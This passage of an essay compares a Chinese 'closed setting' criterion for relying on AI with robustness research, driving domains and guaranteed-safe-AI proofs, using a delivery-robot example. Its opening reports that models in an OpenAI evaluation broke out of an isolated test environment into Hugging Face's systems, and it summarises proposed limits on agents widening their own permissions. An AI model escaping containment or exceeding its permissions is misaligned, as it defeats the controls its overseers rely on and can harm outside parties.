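Agents can also open a setting that people have closed. China News Service reports that, during an internal OpenAI evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model broke out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an environment is about as near to a closed setting as software engineers can get. Chen's examples assume that the AI stays within the limits people set, which is safe to assume of a Go program that can only output moves, but whether a setting is closed to a capable agent depends partly on the agent.

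Fang Binxing (方滨兴), a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, has proposed limits on the agent itself. In a talk on 20 November 2026, which Guangming Online's *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026) summarises, he said that an agent may plan, improve itself, use resources and call tools, but may not rewrite its final goals, approve its own improvements, set up a self-expanding cycle of acquiring resources, or widen its own permissions.

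Fang largely blames unauthorised behaviour on reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for results and so tends to weaken the constraints on how it gets them. AlphaGo Zero also learned by reinforcement, but rewarding it only for winning did no harm because the rules of Go allow no way to win except by playing. An agent on the open web can often get a result in ways its user would never have allowed.

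Limits on permissions can restrict what an agent does, as the short list of treatments restricts Nolla's AI. A user might allow a shopping agent to buy only from three named shops, spend at most $40 a week and send email only after asking. The web pages the agent reads would still be open, but it could take only a few actions, most of which the user could reverse. A separate program would have to enforce the limits, because an instruction in the agent's prompt is also natural language, which Chen regards as open.

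## How the criterion compares with Western accounts of robustness

Robustness is how well a system keeps working when inputs or conditions differ from those its developers prepared it for. Robustness researchers mostly try to make the system cope with a changing world, whereas Chen would first change or narrow the setting where people use it.

Chen and the Western researchers don't seem to have discussed each other's work, so the comparison is an inference from what each has written. None of the English-language works Chen cites in the 2021 paper is about robustness.

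To see the difference, suppose a firm runs small delivery robots on a town's pavements, each with a camera and a neural network trained on film of local streets. Workers mend a stretch of pavement and leave wet concrete. The film contains no wet concrete, and to the camera it looks like any other flat, grey surface. Under the closure criterion, the firm should not have relied on the robots in ordinary streets. It could instead run them on a private campus where builders have to report every repair and put up a barrier that the robots can detect.

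### Distribution shift and adversarial inputs

The wet concrete is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, lists this as one of five practical research problems. Some of the researchers had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings fail on noisy ones, often while reporting high confidence. The paper also imagines a cleaning robot that learns to use harsh chemicals on factory floors and then causes a lot of harm by using them in an office. The researchers wanted systems that could detect when their training had not prepared them for a situation.

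A result in learning theory shows where Chen's remedy fits. In simplified form, it is:

error in use ≤ error in training conditions + gap + λ

The gap measures how much the two sets of conditions differ, and λ is the combined error of the best single rule for both. Suppose the robot misjudges 0.1% of surfaces on familiar streets, the gap is 4 percentage points and λ is 0.2 points. The error on new streets could then be as high as 4.3%, and eliminating every error on familiar streets would lower that limit by only 0.1 points. Robustness researchers try to reduce the gap by getting the network to rely on features that stay the same from place to place, while Chen reduces it by keeping the place from changing.

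When the robot meets something wholly outside its training data, that data alone can't support any guarantee. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that a guarantee then needs additional assumptions. A barrier around every repair can make such an assumption true.

One common assumption, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* discusses, is covariate shift:

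p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x)

Here x is the input, y is the right answer, p₀ describes the training conditions, and p* describes the conditions of use. Some inputs may become more common and others rarer, but a given input still has the same right answer with the same probability. Wet concrete breaks this assumption because a flat, grey patch was nearly always safe to cross in the film but isn't on this street.

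Adversarial inputs are inputs that someone has altered on purpose to make a model fail. In a well-known example from 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could see no difference, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The usual defence is adversarial training:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

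In adversarial training, developers search for the change to each correctly labelled training picture, within a set size limit, that most increases the network's loss, a measure of its error. They then adjust the network's parameters to reduce that loss, so the network learns to give the same answer despite small changes. This doesn't help with wet concrete, where a small change in the picture changes the right answer. Chen's approach would be to keep attackers away from the robot, which is easier on a campus than in a town.

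Ten years after the 2016 paper, robots still cope badly with change. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) is a benchmark that tested 17 robot-arm control systems on simulated tabletop tasks. Their success rates ranged from 63.8% to 98.5% in normal conditions, but fell by 26.5 percentage points on average when the testers moved objects, blocked the arm's path or disturbed the camera during a task. The testers had also noticed that some high-scoring systems kept making the same grasping motion after the object was gone.

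Training for robustness did not help much. Two systems designed to be robust lost 27.8 and 29.7 points, slightly more than the average. A version of another system, with extra training on data from an earlier robustness benchmark, succeeded 63.8% of the time under these changes, compared with 64.6% for the ordinary version. *Beyond Scaffold Splits* (2026) reports a similar result for models that predict how the body handles a drug, where special training penalties changed the error on unfamiliar kinds of molecule by less than 2%. It concludes that what the data cover matters before the choice of training objective, which is close to Chen's view that data must represent the setting.

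A robot might at least notice that something is wrong. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) is about this problem for image classifiers, whose mistakes can be silent and confident. But *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that detection reduces harm without replacing competence. A robot that stops at the edge of the concrete protects its wheels but doesn't deliver the parcel. In *RobotAgentBench* (2026), complete robot agents in open-ended scenes often worked out a suitable task, then made errors in carrying it out and kept retrying.

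Following this research, the delivery firm would film roadworks, test the robot on surfaces it has never encountered, and give it a safe response for when its uncertainty is high. Chen could accept all these measures as useful, but he would deny that they make the robot reliable on an ordinary street.

### Operational design domains

The nearest engineering counterpart to a closed setting is the operational design domain in automated driving, which is the set of conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to work. In J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, these conditions include geography, time of day, weather and road features. Under the standard, a "Level 4" vehicle drives itself only within its domain and has to reach a safe state without human help if something goes wrong, usually by stopping. A "Level 5" vehicle is one with no such limits on where or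 when it can drive itself.

Waymo applies the idea to its robotaxis. It chooses a city, maps it in detail, and has remote staff who can send advice when a car's software can't resolve a situation. It took passengers on city streets for years before it opened motorway trips to the public in November 2025. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported on 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver, up to January of that year. They found that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

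Choosing an operational design domain resembles the step in Chen's procedure where engineers pick one part of an industry. But the domain limits the driving conditions, not most of the events that can happen under them. A mattress can fall off a lorry, or a child can run out from behind a van, on a sunny afternoon in a fully mapped street. The setting is therefore open by Chen's definition, and Waymo's record there is good. If relying on AI means expecting it to do better than people, that record counts against the claim that existing AI can be relied on only in closed settings.

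The record is weaker as a guarantee. Road crashes in the United States kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do better, a company would need roughly 250 million miles without a death, more than four times the distance in the 2025 report. A record from one city also may not apply in another, where people drive differently. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for software that predicts how road users will move, measures this problem with two scores: "quality" compares a model with a simple baseline, and "stability" compares it with the same model trained without the shift. A company needs both scores because a predictor that performs equally badly in every city still gets a perfect stability score.

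The fallback can also fail because of an event inside the domain. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a rival of Waymo. The robotaxi braked but hit her. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally the safe thing to do, and the street, the weather and the hour were within Cruise's permitted conditions.

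The delivery firm could exclude roadworks from its robot's domain, but this works only if the robot or someone else can tell when it has reached them, and the robot's camera does not distinguish roadworks from ordinary pavement. The firm might instead ask the council for a daily list of repairs and block those streets on the robot's map. This is close to what Chen would advise, except that the firm restricts where the robot goes without changing the street. The morning's list would also omit any roadworks that started later that day, such as repairs to a burst pipe.

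### Guaranteed safe AI

"Guaranteed safe AI" is closer to Chen's own way of working. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. One form of the result is:

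P(the AI's behaviour meets the specification | world model) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is the largest risk that people are prepared to accept.

Chen's 2024 scheme for factories has a similar structure, with the knowledge base as its world model. It also has the same weakness, because a proved guarantee can fail in practice if the model is wrong. Suppose the delivery firm's world model puts the chance that a grey patch is soft at one in 100,000, and the robot crosses ten patches on each trip. The verifier could certify that the robot sinks on at most one trip in 10,000. If a wave of repairs raises the true chance to one in 1,000, the robot could sink on nearly one trip in 100 even though the proof is still valid.

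Dalrymple and colleagues' world model can include uncertainty, which Chen's standard language has to remove. The firm could write into the model that any unfamiliar grey surface may be soft, and the verifier would then approve only a robot that tests the ground or goes round it. The robot would be safe in more streets than Chen would allow it to enter, but it might spend much of the day testing dry pavement. A deployer has to decide how much caution is worthwhile and specify in advance what counts as harm.

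Since 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded a £59 million programme, with Dalrymple as its first director, to develop the approach. The proof now looks easier to produce than the model it relies on. Whitfield Diffie, a cryptographer who shared the 2015 Turing Award, spoke in favour of formal methods at a Beijing conference in June 2026, according to 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体* (2026). He said that current approaches, which depend on feedback control, work poorly, and that developers should instead write a formal specification, then the program, then a proof that the program meets it. He expects AI to do these proofs. The machine-checked proofs of 2026 make that expectation reasonable for mathematics and software. They help much less with a pavement, because someone still has to find out which surfaces are soft and put them in the model.

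### Robustness research in China

Many Chinese researchers work on robustness too. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Artificial Intelligence Resilience*, published in *中国工程科学*. They divide resilience into robustness, defence against attacks, recovery and the ability to improve, and count tolerance of distribution shift as part of robustness. Fang Binxing, one of the co-authors, later proposed limits on what agents may do.

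Li and colleagues describe each model as having a "robustness region" (稳健性域) within the larger space of things it can do. The model works normally inside this region and still produces answers outside it, but nobody can be sure those outside answers are accurate. The region resembles a closed setting, except that its boundary marks the limits of the model's competence instead of enclosing a part of the world. Chen's engineers can inspect a workshop for gaps in its controls, whereas developers can find the edge of a robustness region only by testing. Li and colleagues want to widen the region with more varied data and harder training, but they report that robust training can cost more than ten times as much as ordinary training and usually makes a model less usable, and that laboratory tests can't fully reproduce the uncertainty of the real world.

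For the delivery robot, their approach would add a plan for what to do after a mistake. The robot should detect that its wheels are slipping, switch to a safe mode and try another route, and the firm should use the incident to improve the next version. *Semantic Task Planning for Service Robots in Open World* describes a simpler form of this, in which a robot makes a plan, carries it out, checks for unexpected changes and plans again. Chen would also want the robot's setting to be closed.

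Other Chinese engineers' views are further from Chen's. *工程系统深度神经网络鲁棒性* (Jin Long, Chen Liangming and colleagues, 2026) describes a "robustness gap" (鲁棒性鸿沟) between fragile neural networks and what engineering requires of them, and reviews ways to make the networks stronger for factories, power grids and automated driving. Chen asks factories to write exact models, but *人工智能驱动的自动化专刊序言* (Luo Biao and colleagues, 2026), the preface to a special issue on automation, calls for a break with theories based on exact models and fixed rules, so that machines can make robust decisions in open and complex environments.

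Chinese researchers therefore disagree with one another as well as with Western researchers. Chen's own career shows the same division, since KeJia competed at RoboCup@Home in what *Understanding User Instructions by Utilizing Open Knowledge for Service Robots* calls a "realistic non-standardized home environment".

### The case against each approach

Robustness researchers could object that Chen gives up the uses where AI would be most valuable. Nobody can close a flooded town before sending in a rescue robot. A delivery robot that works only on a campus can't help a housebound person on a street with broken pavements, who needs it more than students who could walk to get lunch. And if Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, as its figures suggest, keeping them off the road until someone had closed the streets would have led to more injuries. The criterion doesn't include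 this comparison because it covers only how dependable the AI is, not how dependable the alternative is.

Chen could object in turn that a good test result gives no assurance about cases that nobody foresaw. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* covers 42 kinds of change, all of which had to be chosen in advance. Results can differ widely even between closely related tests. One system, LingBot-VA, succeeded 56.7% of the time when the target container was moved before the task began, but only 29.2% when it was moved partway through. When the camera was changed instead, the system succeeded 6.3% of the time if the change came beforehand and 60.8% if it came during the task. If the result of one test is such a poor guide to the result of a similar one, it is hard to see how a set of tests could give assurance about an unforeseen case such as wet concrete.

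Chen's objection is strongest where a single mistake can kill and failures are too rare to measure. It is weaker for robotaxis, because minor crashes are common enough to measure and human drivers provide a standard for comparison. The objection also applies partly to closure, since someone has to foresee what the barriers must keep out. A campus with a strict register of building work can still have a burst pipe, and the robot would then need to handle an unforeseen event, an ability that Chen's method was meant to make unnecessary.
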